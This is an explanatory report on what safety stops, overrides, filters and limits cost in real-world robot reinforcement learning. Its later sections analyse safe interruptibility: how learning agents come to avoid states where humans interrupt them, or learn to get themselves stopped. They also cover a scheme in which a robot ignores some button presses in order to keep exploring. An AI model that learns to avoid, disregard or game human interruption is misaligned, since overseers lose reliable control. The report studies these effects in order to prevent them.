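# The cost of safety interventions in real-world policy learning, and who bears it

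## What a safety intervention is and what it can cost

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to make high scores more likely. When the machine is a robot, some trials would break something or hurt someone, so a person or an automatic system has to step in. A safety intervention is any act meant to prevent harm by stopping, replacing or altering what the robot was about to do. Interventions use up robot time, training data and human labour, and they can make the robot better or worse at its job.

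In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to plug a USB cable into a computer motherboard. The cable lay loose on a table, and the arm had to grip the connector, push it into the slot and let go. A stop button would only have let the operator end an attempt, but the operator held a SpaceMouse, a 3D mouse that steers the arm directly, and so could correct the arm and let it carry on.

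Ten times a second, the software reads the state, which consists of the camera images, the position and speed of the gripper, and the forces on it. It responds with an action, here a small movement of the arm plus a command to the gripper. The policy is the learned rule that maps the state to the action. One round of sensing and acting is an interaction, the unit in which researchers count training data. An episode is one attempt at the task, here at most 120 interactions (12 seconds). After each episode, a reset puts the cable and the arm back for the next attempt. It matters whether a person or a script does this, but Luo and colleagues are inconsistent about the USB task. Their main text gives it as an example of a reset by hand, while their training settings list a scripted reset.

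The policy earns a reward when an image classifier detects that the task is complete, and a small penalty discourages needless use of the gripper. The discount factor, γ, shrinks rewards that arrive late. The policy is trained to maximize the expected sum E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where r is the reward for taking action a in state s and t is the number of interactions since the episode began. The value of a state is the sum the policy can expect from there onwards. The USB task used γ = 0.98, so (leaving the gripper penalty aside) a success worth 1 counts for about 0.30 after 60 interactions and about 0.09 after 120. A speed limit that doubled the length of each attempt from 60 to 120 interactions would therefore cut the discounted reward for a success by more than two thirds, even if the plug went in every time.

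Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. The software usually does this by adding random noise to its actions. On a real robot, this can break the limits that keep the machine safe, often causing "a major system failure" (Robohub, *Robot reinforcement learning*, 2021). *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which people blocked the worst moves of programs playing Atari games. It explains that learning alone cannot solve the problem, because a learner with no prior knowledge and no model of its surroundings will not avoid a disastrous action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and scored badly for it.

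On-policy algorithms learn only from actions that the current policy chose, while off-policy algorithms can also use actions from elsewhere, such as older versions of the policy, demonstrations or a person's corrections. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a set of lessons from several robot-learning projects, reports that off-policy methods are roughly ten times more data-efficient. When a person or a filter picks the action, an on-policy algorithm can't learn from it. Luo and colleagues used an off-policy algorithm and kept the operator's corrections as training data.

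### Four kinds of intervention

A stop halts the machine to prevent imminent harm, and usually ends the attempt. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes one second by second, from a workshop in which dancers performed with robot arms while operators stood by with red buttons. At 27 seconds the arm changes direction and moves quickly towards a dancer's legs. At 29 seconds it is close to her left thigh, and the operator presses the button. The power shuts off and the arm freezes with a loud clunk. The operator, who has been watching intently the whole time with her hand over the button, says sorry.

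Sensors can also trigger a stop. The arm in *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) halts when it detects an external force above 5 newtons, about the weight of half a kilogram.

Stopping is not safe for every machine. An arm bolted to a bench can lose power and stay where it is, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore treats a humanoid's emergency stop as a manoeuvre that needs a fallback controller, a trusted controller that takes over from the policy and brings the robot to safety. Even a good fallback controller cannot stop the robot safely from every posture. The system in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) estimates whether a stop can succeed from the robot's current state and switches to a damped fall if it predicts failure.

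An override replaces the policy's action while the attempt continues, and a takeover is an override that a person sustains for a stretch of time. Luo and colleagues' operator took over when the arm was heading for a state it could not recover from, and also when it was stuck repeating poor behavior. In *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026), which covers similar insertion tasks, the operator held down a button to pause the policy and then pushed the arm by hand. The operator could do this for any "unsafe or suboptimal behavior." Takeovers therefore prevent wasted attempts as well as broken parts. Because a raw count of takeovers includes those made for teaching as well as for safety, using it to measure the cost of safety overstates that cost.

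Takeovers also depend on the person responding quickly enough. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, the handover delay needs an upper bound, and if the delay is longer than the remaining safety margin, the robot needs something safe to do while it waits.

A safety filter automatically checks every action that the policy proposes and replaces the unsafe ones before they reach the motors. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define the ideal filter as a function φ(s, a). If action a keeps the machine among the states from which it can stay safe indefinitely, φ returns a unchanged, and otherwise it returns a different action that does. The filter therefore prevents the machine from entering a state in which an accident is unavoidable. A car doing 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not hit anything yet,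 but no action will save it, so a filter that first intervenes at that point is too late. A permissive filter changes few actions beyond those it must change. Oh and colleagues dispute many researchers' assumption that filtering reduces performance.

Limits set in advance rule out whole classes of action before the policy proposes anything. The grasping robots in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* could not move outside the space above their bin, and engineers could also cap the arm's speed. The Soma cube arm keeps its joints 5 or 10 degrees short of their limits. Preset limits cover only what someone has modelled. A geometric model of the bin does not include the objects in it, so the paper recommends adding a force sensor that stops the arm on impact. Robohub describes a more thorough version, tested on simulated air hockey, in which every action open to the policy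 respects the constraints by construction. The article acknowledges that this protection holds only step by step. A prey animal that dodges each predator at every step can still end up trapped by the pack.

### Interactions, hours and final performance

The claim that a safety measure slows learning can mean at least two things: that the policy needs more interactions to learn, or that it needs more hours. People often confuse both with how well the policy performs after training.

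The USB task shows that the number of interactions can be a poor guide to training time. Training took 2.5 hours, but its 50,000 interactions, at ten a second, account for only about 83 minutes. The other 67 minutes or so went on everything else that Luo and colleagues include in their total time, such as scripted motions, intended stops and computing, which they do not break down. The ratio is similar for inserting a memory card (32,000 interactions in 1.5 hours) and a solid-state drive (21,000 in one hour). A stop followed by a slow reset adds to the hours but may add no interactions.

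Final performance consists mainly of the success rate and the cycle time, which is how long a successful attempt takes. Both should be measured with the policy acting on its own. *Physical AI* calls for separate evaluation of autonomous and human-assisted outcomes, and Luo and colleagues' comparison with an imitation-learning method shows why. People intervened so often during that method's training that its success curve probably overstated how well the policy performed by itself. It is also useful to report the intervention rate, the share of interactions in which someone or something other than the policy is in control. *ReF-HIL* (2026), another study of robot learning with human corrections, reports autonomous success, human intervention and execution efficiency separately.

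A safety intervention can slow learning even when final performance is similar. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) compares robot arms with and without a safety filter (there called a shield), working near an animated human figure. The arm without the filter had a safety-critical collision in about 20% of episodes, while the arm with it had none. Their success rates were similar, but the unfiltered arm learned slightly faster, so a comparison of learning speed alone would favor the more dangerous arm.

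The effect of a force limit depends on where the engineer puts it. In *SERL*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained an arm to insert connectors into a circuit board. The arm's low-level controller behaves like a spring, pushing harder the further the target is from the arm's actual position. Capping that distance at Δ limits the force to at most kₚΔ + 2k_dΔf, where kₚ is the stiffness, k_d the damping and f the controller's frequency. Fragile parts need a Δ on the order of micrometres.

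Suppose the cap Δ is 10 micrometres. If it applies to the policy's own actions, crossing 10 centimetres takes 10,000 interactions, or nearly 17 minutes for a single approach, which would make learning impractically slow. SERL puts the cap in the low-level controller instead, which runs 100 times for every action of the policy. The arm can then move up to a millimetre per action and cross the same distance in ten seconds, with the same bound on force.

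That recovers the learning time but may worsen final performance. Johannsmeier and Narang tested a controller that clips the gap in this way and found that the arm trailed its target by about 100 millimetres on average along one axis, compared with 17 for their own design, which limits speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Policies trained with their system finished insertions 23% to 48% faster, and the researchers attribute most of that to the controller. Their system differed in more than the clipping, and three of the four tasks had only one training run each, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to clipping. Still, a limit that did not appear to lengthen training may have added seconds to every insertion.

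### Who pays

The table sets out who can end up with the bill, both when something intervenes and when nothing does.

| Payer | What intervening can cost | What not intervening can cost |
|---|---|---|
| The learner | Fewer data per hour, attempts cut short, actions in the data that the policy did not choose | Attempts lost to crashes, no data at all during repairs |
| The owner | Robot time, computing, the engineering of filters and limits | Worn gearboxes, broken parts, repairs |
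| The operator | Constant attention, corrections, resets | Clearing up after falls and collisions |
| The customer | Slower service, unfinished jobs | Damaged goods, failed jobs |
| Bystanders | A machine that stops in the way, or falls when it stops | Injury |

The table lists the learner only for bookkeeping, since it is software and its losses fall on someone else. The owner can make up for missing data with more training, which takes more robot hours, or ship the policy as it is and leave the customer with a worse one.

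The right-hand column is easy to forget because a training run with no interventions looks cheap until something breaks. *How to Train Your Robot* reports that unprotected exploration can damage a robot through repeated falls, self-collisions, and jerky motions that wear out gearboxes and motors. The operator then bears the costly repairs and extra manual work. Wear also reduces performance. In one grasping project, worn fingers reduced the best policy's performance by 5% after as few as 800 grasps, even in ordinary use.

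Operators' work is also hard to see from the outside. On the memory-card task, Johannsmeier and Narang compared two ways of correcting the same arm under the same controller. The cumulative intervention count averaged 5,205 with the SpaceMouse and 3,325 with hand guidance. The finished policies succeeded 99% and 98% of the time, respectively, so the success rates don't show that the SpaceMouse required over 50% more interventions. One trained operator made all the corrections, so other people's figures could be quite different. The intervention count also leaves out the work of watching, which the woman with the red button did throughout that 40-second video, though she pressed the button only once.

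An owner who pays for safety engineering can save on labour. The robot joint in *Real-Time Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Force Control* (2023) had six protective mechanisms, and with them it learned overnight for 12 hours with no operator present. But a shut-off that protects the hardware also stops the learning, and if that happens just after everyone has gone home, the owner loses a night of training.

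## How stops and resets use up robot time and cut data short

Losing a night's training to one tripped shut-off is an extreme case. Most stops take seconds or minutes, and halting the machine is often the quickest part. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) worked out how long each stage of a stop takes for a humanoid that moves small cubes between two stations beside a conveyor. The humanoid was doing a fixed job, but a robot in training would go through the same stages.

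A person triggers a stop by breaking a beam in the light curtain across the open side of the work cell. The curtain, the safety controller and the wireless link take 65 to 120 milliseconds to get the stop command to the robot, which then takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to halt. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, assuming the wireless link is working normally. The controller waits up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as dead, and adding that full delay brings the total to almost 1.3 seconds.

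After a stop, someone has to inspect the scene, because a stop in the middle of a pick or a drop can leave the cube anywhere. The robot stays halted even after the person has stepped out of the beam, because the safety standards forbid an automatic restart. An operator must clear the cell or release the emergency button, and then acknowledge the stop on a control panel. In a training run, the operator would also have to reset the cube and the robot before the next attempt. Ding and colleagues timed the halt, which takes about a second, but not the wait that follows, because they left their trials of repeated resets and restarts to a follow-up study.

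### The useful share of robot time

Let T be the average running time between stops and R the average time lost per stop, from the trigger to the restart. The useful share of robot time is then T/(T+R). A robot that takes 10 steps a second could collect 288,000 interactions in an eight-hour day if it never stopped. If it loses one minute per stop and stops after every 2 minutes of running, the share is 2/3 and it collects about 192,000. If it stops after every 20 minutes of running instead, the share is 20/21 and it collects about 274,000. The table also covers shorter and longer stops.

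| Running time between stops | 10 seconds lost per stop | 1 minute lost per stop | 10 minutes lost per stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 266,000 | 192,000 | 48,000 |
| 20 minutes | 286,000 | 274,000 | 192,000 |

The figure of 192,000 appears twice because the share depends only on the ratio of R to T. Resetting ten times faster therefore saves the same amount of robot time as stopping a tenth as often. An owner who wants more data per day can build a faster reset without making the trigger less sensitive.

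Only the extra time in R counts as time lost to safety, since attempts end and need resets anyway. A stop two seconds before the end of an attempt adds little beyond the inspection. The USB task had a useful share of about 55% (83 minutes of interaction in 2.5 hours), but much of the rest would have gone to routine resets and computing even if nothing had gone wrong.

Some laboratories no longer need a person to reset the scene. In *ENPIRE* (2026), software agents run robot training and restore the scene after each success or failure. They can also return the robot to the hardest phase, such as just before a pin goes into its hole, so that it spends its practice time where the policy is weakest. Another approach is to choose tasks that undo each other. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) describes earlier work in which a robot hand trained this way for more than 60 hours without a human reset.

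Resetting less often also has a drawback. *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn without separate episodes, found that policies gained less from each interaction when the scene was returned to its starting layout less often. This was partly because of the arm's position. The policies were large pretrained models that had learned from arms starting in a typical pose, but without resets the arm began each task wherever the last one had left it. Returning just the arm to its starting pose helped, and ordinary motion-planning software can do that with nobody present, although it can't pick a part up off the floor.

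### What the learner never sees

A stop also prevents the robot from collecting data on what would have happened next. When the operator in the dance workshop pressed the red button, the arm was close to the dancer's thigh. If the arm had been learning, its record would have ended at the button press, without showing whether it would have hit her or swung past. After the reset, it would have collected more data on the start of the task, which it had already recorded many times.

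The software still has to write something down for the last step before the stop. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate the value of each state and keep correcting the estimate towards a learning target:

y = r + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and V(s′) is the current estimate of the next state's value. The second term, γV(s′), accounts for expected future reward, so it must be dropped when no future reward is possible.

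*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. In a termination, the robot has reached a state after which it can receive no more reward, so the next state's value is 0. In a truncation, somebody stopped the episode when it could have continued, so the learner keeps its estimate of the next state's value.

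Suppose that the arm receives no reward on its last step, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the learner's estimate of the next state's value is 0.8. The target is 0 if the software records the stop as an ending, and 0 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 if it records a cut-off. The same movement is therefore treated as worthless in the first case and as nearly as good as the estimate for the next state in the second. If the software mixes the labels, the movement's estimated value drifts towards an average that is wrong for both cases.

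In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues measured how much the wrong label harms learning when the interruption is a time limit. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop, in episodes of only 200 steps. When the time limit was correctly recorded as a cut-off, the robot learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours, and did significantly better than the standard version, which treated each time limit as an ending. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements from the correction, particularly on two simulated walking tasks where robots often reached the time limit.

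The error is worse for off-policy learners, which reuse old data. As the policy changes, it runs out of time in different places, so the old records contradict the new ones. In a simulated maze, Pardo and colleagues found that a standard learner did much worse when it stored more past experience. Once the learner handled time limits correctly, the amount stored made almost no difference. Robot learners depend heavily on stored data because fresh data are so hard to collect, so the error could harm them considerably.

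Cut-offs can also introduce an error into the learner's estimates, because the next state stored in memory is usually the first state of the following episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a software library for these calculations, warns that this state's value cannot be used to estimate the reward that would have followed without the cut-off. On a real robot, the mistake would in effect teach the learner that a stop instantly returns the arm to its starting position, with the cable tidy again.

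### Is a safety stop an ending or a cut-off?

Pardo and colleagues argue that their correction is valid for any early stop that the environment did not cause. But their experiments used time limits, which expire regardless of what the robot is doing, so they don't show that every safety stop should be treated as a cut-off. A safety stop comes when the robot is doing something risky, and Towers and colleagues define a termination as an episode ending for any reason that depends on the state. Under that definition, most safety stops would be terminations rather than cut-offs.

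Whether to record a stop as an ending depends on why the robot stopped. If a visitor walked through the light curtain, the robot's last movement didn't cause the stop, and recording an ending would teach the policy to avoid a good movement. If the arm exceeded a force limit that will still apply after training, the same stop will end the job when the robot is in use, so recording an ending is accurate.

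A stop just short of a collision is harder to handle. Recording it as a cut-off keeps the value of 0.8, but that figure is the learner's estimate for states it never visits. The operator always intervenes first, so no later experience corrects the estimate. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable predictions, and recommend varying the starting states so that the learner explores more widely. That won't help if every route into the region ends in a stop. The policy may keep returning to the same dangerous spot and incur R each time.

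Recording a stop as an ending fixes this only if the task's rewards are positive. Many tasks give a negative reward for every step to encourage speed. With a reward of −1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and a next state worth −20, recording the stop as an ending gives a target of −1, while recording it as a cut-off gives −20.8. Because the ending's target is much higher, the policy would learn to get itself stopped. A penalty for being stopped can remove that incentive.

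### Polishing under safety limits

*CHEQ-ing the Box* (Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe, 2025) shows how severely stops can limit the data a learner collects. The task was to move a polishing tool along a curved, bridge-shaped workpiece while pressing with a steady force of 5 newtons. An attempt ended, and the learner received a penalty of 1, if contact force exceeded 25 newtons, speed exceeded half a metre per second, or the tool left a box around the workpiece or went outside its angle limits.

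In simulation, the researchers compared three learners over ten runs each. The first was a standard off-policy algorithm under these limits. In its first 300,000 steps it covered less than half the length of the task, and it never learned to polish properly. Its early random movements broke the limits, and each violation ended the attempt before the tool had got far along the workpiece. The learner rarely reached the far end, so it could not improve there.

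The second learner used the same algorithm with the limits switched off. It learned the task, but more than 6,000 episodes included at least one failure. That many failures would cause a great deal of wear on a real arm.

The third, CHEQ, mixed the learned policy with a simple hand-written controller that already followed the path roughly:

action = (1 − λ) × controller's action + λ × policy's action

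The weight λ stays low where the learner is unsure of itself. CHEQ gauges this by training several value estimators side by side and measuring how far they disagree. Early in training the controller does most of the work and carries the tool along the whole workpiece, so the policy gets data from the far end too. As the estimators come to agree, λ rises towards 1 and the policy takes over. CHEQ trained under the same limits as the first learner, had 56 failures and slightly outperformed the unrestricted one. (The paper describes the drop in failures as three orders of magnitude, but from about 6,000 to 56 is two.)

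So the limits alone did not prevent learning, which depended on how often the learner ran into them. The comparison can't separate the effect of the missing data from that of the penalty, because switching off the limits removed both. It also leaves out the robot time that thousands of stops would have taken on hardware, because simulated resets take almost no time.

Cramer and colleagues report real-arm results only for CHEQ, so they show the standard learner failing only in simulation. The real arm polished well after eight hours and 250,000 steps, with five failures. At 20 steps a second, those steps took about three and a half hours, or roughly 43% of the total time. Five failures can't explain the other four and a half hours. Each attempt lasted at most 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, so there must have been over 1,600 attempts, and an overhead of ten seconds or so on each would account for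 the remaining time. The computer could still update the policy while the arm reset.

The low failure count placed other burdens on the owner. Someone had to write the controller, although the researchers deliberately left it untuned. They also chose more cautious settings for λ on the real arm, which they say slowed learning. In the polishing they show from the eight-hour mark, λ was around 0.2, so the hand-written controller still supplied most of each movement.

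### Recovering without a stop

A recovery policy is a second policy used only to bring the robot back to a safer state. If it succeeds, the task policy resumes and the attempt can continue without a reset. In this report's terms, this is an automatic override.

*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes how Google researchers used a recovery policy when training a four-legged robot. They defined a set of states in which the robot was close to falling but could still save itself, based on measures such as its height and body tilt. When the robot entered one of these states, the recovery policy took over and kept control until an approximate model of the robot's motion predicted that the states ahead would be safe.

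The robot learned to walk with less energy and with its feet close together, both without a fall or manual reset. A third task, balancing on two diagonally opposite legs, led to four falls. At the end of an episode the robot walked back to its starting position by itself.

Use of the recovery policy fell from 20% to almost nothing as the robot learned the energy-saving walk. On the two-leg task it fell only from 82.5% to 67.5%, even though the task policy had already practised in simulation, so the robot spent much of its training under the recovery policy. It still improved from one hop on two legs to as many as four. Yang gives no learning curve for a robot without the recovery policy, so these results show that learning can proceed under heavy intervention, but not how much the intervention sped it up or slowed it down.

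*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) provides that comparison for a robot arm inserting a USB connector. Before each action, a trained network called a safety critic estimates the risk that the action will eventually lead to a violation, such as excessive force or contact with a forbidden part of the motherboard. It also estimates how much evidence it has for that prediction. If the risk is too high or there is too little evidence, the recovery policy acts instead.

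The critic learns risk separately from the task's rewards, which avoids some of the problems with endings and cut-offs. Its target is c + (1 − c)γQ, where c is 1 if a violation has just occurred and 0 otherwise, γ is the discount factor, and Q is the estimated risk from the next step onwards. The risk estimate therefore treats a violation as an ending, however the task policy's data label it.

In one representative training run, SEVI's policy reached a success rate of 0.84 after 175 minutes, against 0.69 for an earlier type of safety critic that estimates risk alone. An insertion took 7.6 seconds with SEVI and 11.4 with the earlier method. Shithil and Liu built the comparison system themselves and gave it the same recovery policy, so the difference should come from the decision about when to intervene. The averages over three runs of three hours each are similar:

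| Method on the real USB task | Final success rate | Unsafe events during training |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy (SERL) | 0.71 | 56 |
| Recovery, earlier type of critic | 0.68 | 35 |
| Recovery, SEVI without the evidence check | 0.66 | 32 |
| Recovery, full SEVI | 0.83 | 15 |

With the earlier critic, recovery reduced unsafe events by over a third. The success rate stayed about the same, as the difference of 0.03 is within the spread between runs. The full system had fewer unsafe events and a higher success rate, and the third row suggests that the evidence check was responsible. Three runs per method is a small sample, but full SEVI also had the highest success rate and the fewest unsafe events on two simulated tasks, over five runs each.

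The three hours don't include the preparation. People steered the arm through 200 recoveries from near-failures on the real USB task to train the recovery policy, and the researchers used 50 successful and 50 failed attempts to set the thresholds. They trained the recovery policy in advance because letting it learn by trial and error so close to failure would have caused the damage it was meant to prevent.

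Recovery can also waste time that T/(T+R) does not measure. Early in SEVI's training, control sometimes went back and forth between the two policies. The task policy proposes a bad action, and the recovery policy moves the arm away. Control returns as soon as the next proposal passes the check, but the task policy has barely changed, so it steers the arm toward the same spot and the recovery policy takes over again. The arm keeps moving and the number of interactions keeps rising, but the connector gets no closer to the slot as the 12-second attempt runs down.

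The switching became less frequent as the task policy improved, though Shithil and Liu still list it as a limitation. A stricter condition for handing back control might reduce it. Google's robot had to be on a path its model predicted to be safe before the task policy regained control, whereas SEVI checks one proposed action at a time. But a stricter condition would also leave the task policy in control less often, and neither study measured this tradeoff.

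### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Safety engineers call cutting the power a Category 0 stop. After one, most industrial machines stay safe without power or software. But a humanoid would fall, so Ding and colleagues left the power on in their stop, which they tentatively compare to Category 1, a controlled stop.

ISO, the international standards body, is drafting safety requirements for industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power." The draft, ISO/CD 25785-1, covers legged robots and robots that balance on wheels, in workplaces closed to the public. According to *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice of the proposal from the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless trucks excludes such machines, the standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and a third standard does not apply to industrial sites. The notice adds that companies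 are already using these robots.

A controlled stop can go wrong in ways that cutting power to a bolted-down arm cannot. Halting too abruptly can knock the robot over. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still, so the stopping time depends on when somebody presses the button. Ding and colleagues cut the wireless link to their humanoid in four different ways, three times each, and it came to a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging but far from enough for certification. The power switches in the conventional system they used for comparison have an estimated dangerous failure rate of about one per 700 million hours, and nobody has an equivalent figure for the humanoid's balancing software.

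The longer stop also requires more floor space. The standard method for placing a light curtain assumes a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. In the 1.1 seconds the humanoid may need to stop, that person covers almost 1.8 metres, which is more than the shorter side of the 3 by 1.5 metre cell. The method also adds a margin, and the robot may be walking towards the person.

Forcing a humanoid robot to stop upright during a fast run or a sharp turn can do more harm than a controlled fall, according to *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*. The paper's stop policy succeeded from 96.4% of nearly 180,000 simulated starting states, all unlike those it had trained on. If the same rate held on a real robot that stopped after every 20 minutes of operation, or about 23 times in an eight-hour day, at least one stop would fail on most days. Ordinary work should be easier than those tests,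 but a fall could take up far more time than the one minute assumed earlier for R.

Finding out which states a robot can safely stop from itself takes a lot of robot time. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* points out that a collision is obvious at once, whereas testing a stop means running the whole manoeuvre to see whether the robot stays upright. A real robot also has to get into each posture before anyone can test a stop from it. The researchers therefore used a simulator to replay states recorded on the real robot and test stops from them, concentrating on states near the boundary between successful and failed stops.

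The monitor triggers a stop when the estimated chance of stopping safely falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the robot safer but interrupts its work more often. The method also assumes a well-trained policy, which a humanoid still learning its job does not have. Each policy update can lead the humanoid into postures the monitor has not encountered, and that is when someone is most likely to press the stop button.

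## How overrides change what the policy learns

An override usually uses less robot time than a stop, because the attempt continues. But it adds actions the policy didn't choose to the training data. The policy can then learn to avoid places where people override it, or to rely on the override and keep proposing the same bad action.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for fetching boxes from outside, which matters more to the owner. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the software scores those interrupted trips as 0, the average trip is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort. With these rewards, the same happens whenever rain interrupts more than 40% of trips.

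This calculation counts a whole trip as one decision, but in the paper's diagram, going outside is a separate step with no reward. If the diagram is taken literally, a trip would earn 1 over two steps, or 0.5 per step, and the robot would prefer sorting even in dry weather.

Throwing away the interrupted trips would fix this case, since only dry trips worth 1 would remain, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting data is likely to introduce its own bias. Suppose an operator steps in only when a fast approach is about to go wrong. Deleting those attempts leaves only the fast approaches that went well, so the policy learns to go fast.

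The robot's preference for sorting may not be a mistake. If somebody will still be carrying it in from the rain after training, a trip yields 0.5 on average, and sorting earns more. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that adapting to interruptions collects the most reward, but they want the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. That is the right aim when the interruptions will end with training, for instance because the owner is going to fit a rain cover.

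### Why Q-learning can ignore an override and Sarsa can't

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary switch to another policy by the robot. Whether the interruption affects the learned values depends on the update rule. They compare two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table of Q(s, a), the estimated value of taking action a in state s, and adjust one entry after every step.

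Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. As before, r is the reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the next state. Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, regardless of what the robot does there. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, even if someone else chose it.

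Say an arm moves a plug into position above a socket. From there it can insert the plug, worth 1, or back off, worth 0.2. The operator sees a finger near the socket and makes the arm back off. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.9, Q-learning's target for the move into position is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while Sarsa's is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the operator intervenes there every time, Sarsa's estimate settles at 0.18 and the policy starts to avoid a good position.

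Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change, which they call Safe Sarsa. When someone interrupts the robot, the software draws a′ from the policy itself instead of using the action the robot carried out. They prove that, like Q-learning, Safe Sarsa eventually learns the same policy as it would have without interruptions, provided that the robot explores enough.

Their proof that ordinary Sarsa fails uses a machine with two states, s₁ and s₂, and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In s₁, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the machine in s₁, while action a earns 1 and leads to s₂. In s₂, action a also earns 1, but an interruption forces action b, which earns 0. Without interruptions, the machine should always choose a, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

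Now suppose an interruption comes half the time in s₂. The total for always choosing a is then less than

1 + 0.5 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) + 0.5²/(1 − 0.5) = 1.75.

The true total is even lower, because this sum allows for only one possible interruption and assumes full reward afterwards. Always choosing b earns 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. A learner that takes interruptions into account therefore settles on b and never enters s₂ again, so it is no longer interrupted, but it gives up 0.2 of the 2 available.

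On a real robot, this kind of avoidance would look like progress to anyone watching the intervention rate. The operator would have less to do because the robot would no longer go where it had needed help. If the job includes work in those places, the customer would be left with that work undone.

### What certain interruption does to exploration

Q-learning can be unaffected by interruptions only if the robot keeps trying every action in every state. If an operator or filter always overrides the policy in some state, the robot carries out only the override there, and the policy's own choice is never tested.

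Orseau and Armstrong get around this by letting the robot disregard some interruptions. In their scheme, θ is the probability that the robot obeys once somebody has pressed the button. It rises towards 1 as the number of visits to the state, n, goes up, while ε, the probability of a random action, falls:

θ = 1 − c′/√n and ε = c/√n

The constants c and c′ lie between 0 and 1. To try any given action, the robot has to disregard the interruption, explore at random, and pick that action from the m available. The probability of all three is (1/m) × (c/√n) × (c′/√n) = cc′/(mn). This probability shrinks slowly enough that, given unlimited visits, the robot tries every action infinitely often.

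A real robot can visit a state only a limited number of times. With four actions and c = c′ = 1, the probability that it tries an action other than the policy's current top action or the interrupter's choice is 1/(4n) on visit n. That adds up to an average of about 2.4 such tries in 10,000 visits, which would take about 28 hours if the robot returned to the state once per ten-second attempt. After a million visits, the total is only 3.6.

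The schedule that allows those 2.4 tries also has the robot disregard the button about 199 times in the 10,000 visits, if somebody presses it every time. The robot always ignores the first press, and on the hundredth visit there is still a one in ten chance that it carries on. The protection is therefore weakest early in training, when the policy is at its worst. The paper's other schedule, 1 − c′/log t, depends on the total number of steps t and approaches full obedience even more slowly. With c′ = 1, the robot would disregard about 11% of presses at step 10,000. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether a faster schedule could keep the guarantee.

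A red button that protects a dancer's leg has to work every time. If the robot is always interrupted in a given state, the guarantee no longer covers that state. The untried actions keep their initial values in the table, or a neural network estimates their values from similar states. Q-learning then uses the highest estimate as the value of the state, so a single overestimate can keep drawing the robot back, as it can after a stop recorded as a cut-off. The owner can test the blocked actions in a simulator, or have the software mark them as bad without trying them. The simulator takes engineering time, and marking actions as bad reduces performance if some of them were fine.

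### A general model of modified actions

Operators, filters and worn motors can all change a robot's actions. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, cover all three with one model. They add a function P_A(a | π, s) to the standard description of a learning problem. It gives the probability that the machine carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. They call the policy's own choices the virtual policy and what the machine does the empirical policy, then work out what various learning rules converge to.

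| Learning rule | What it uses to value the next state | Response to modified actions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The action with the highest estimate | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action drawn from the policy | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action the machine carried out | Avoids states where they will cost reward, but ignores them when choosing the current action |
| Evolution strategies | Nothing, as they score each whole policy by its total reward | Adapts fully |

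Virtual Sarsa works the same way as Safe Sarsa. Empirical Sarsa, which is ordinary Sarsa, adapts only partly to overrides. An arm trained with it would avoid a corner of the workspace where the operator always takes over, but if it ended up there anyway, it would keep proposing the blocked move. Empirical Sarsa can also fail to settle on any policy.

Q-learning and Sarsa differ because of which next action goes into the learning target. Earlier researchers attributed the difference to Q-learning being off-policy and Sarsa being on-policy. Langlois and Everitt show that this is wrong, because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still learns the same policy as Q-learning.

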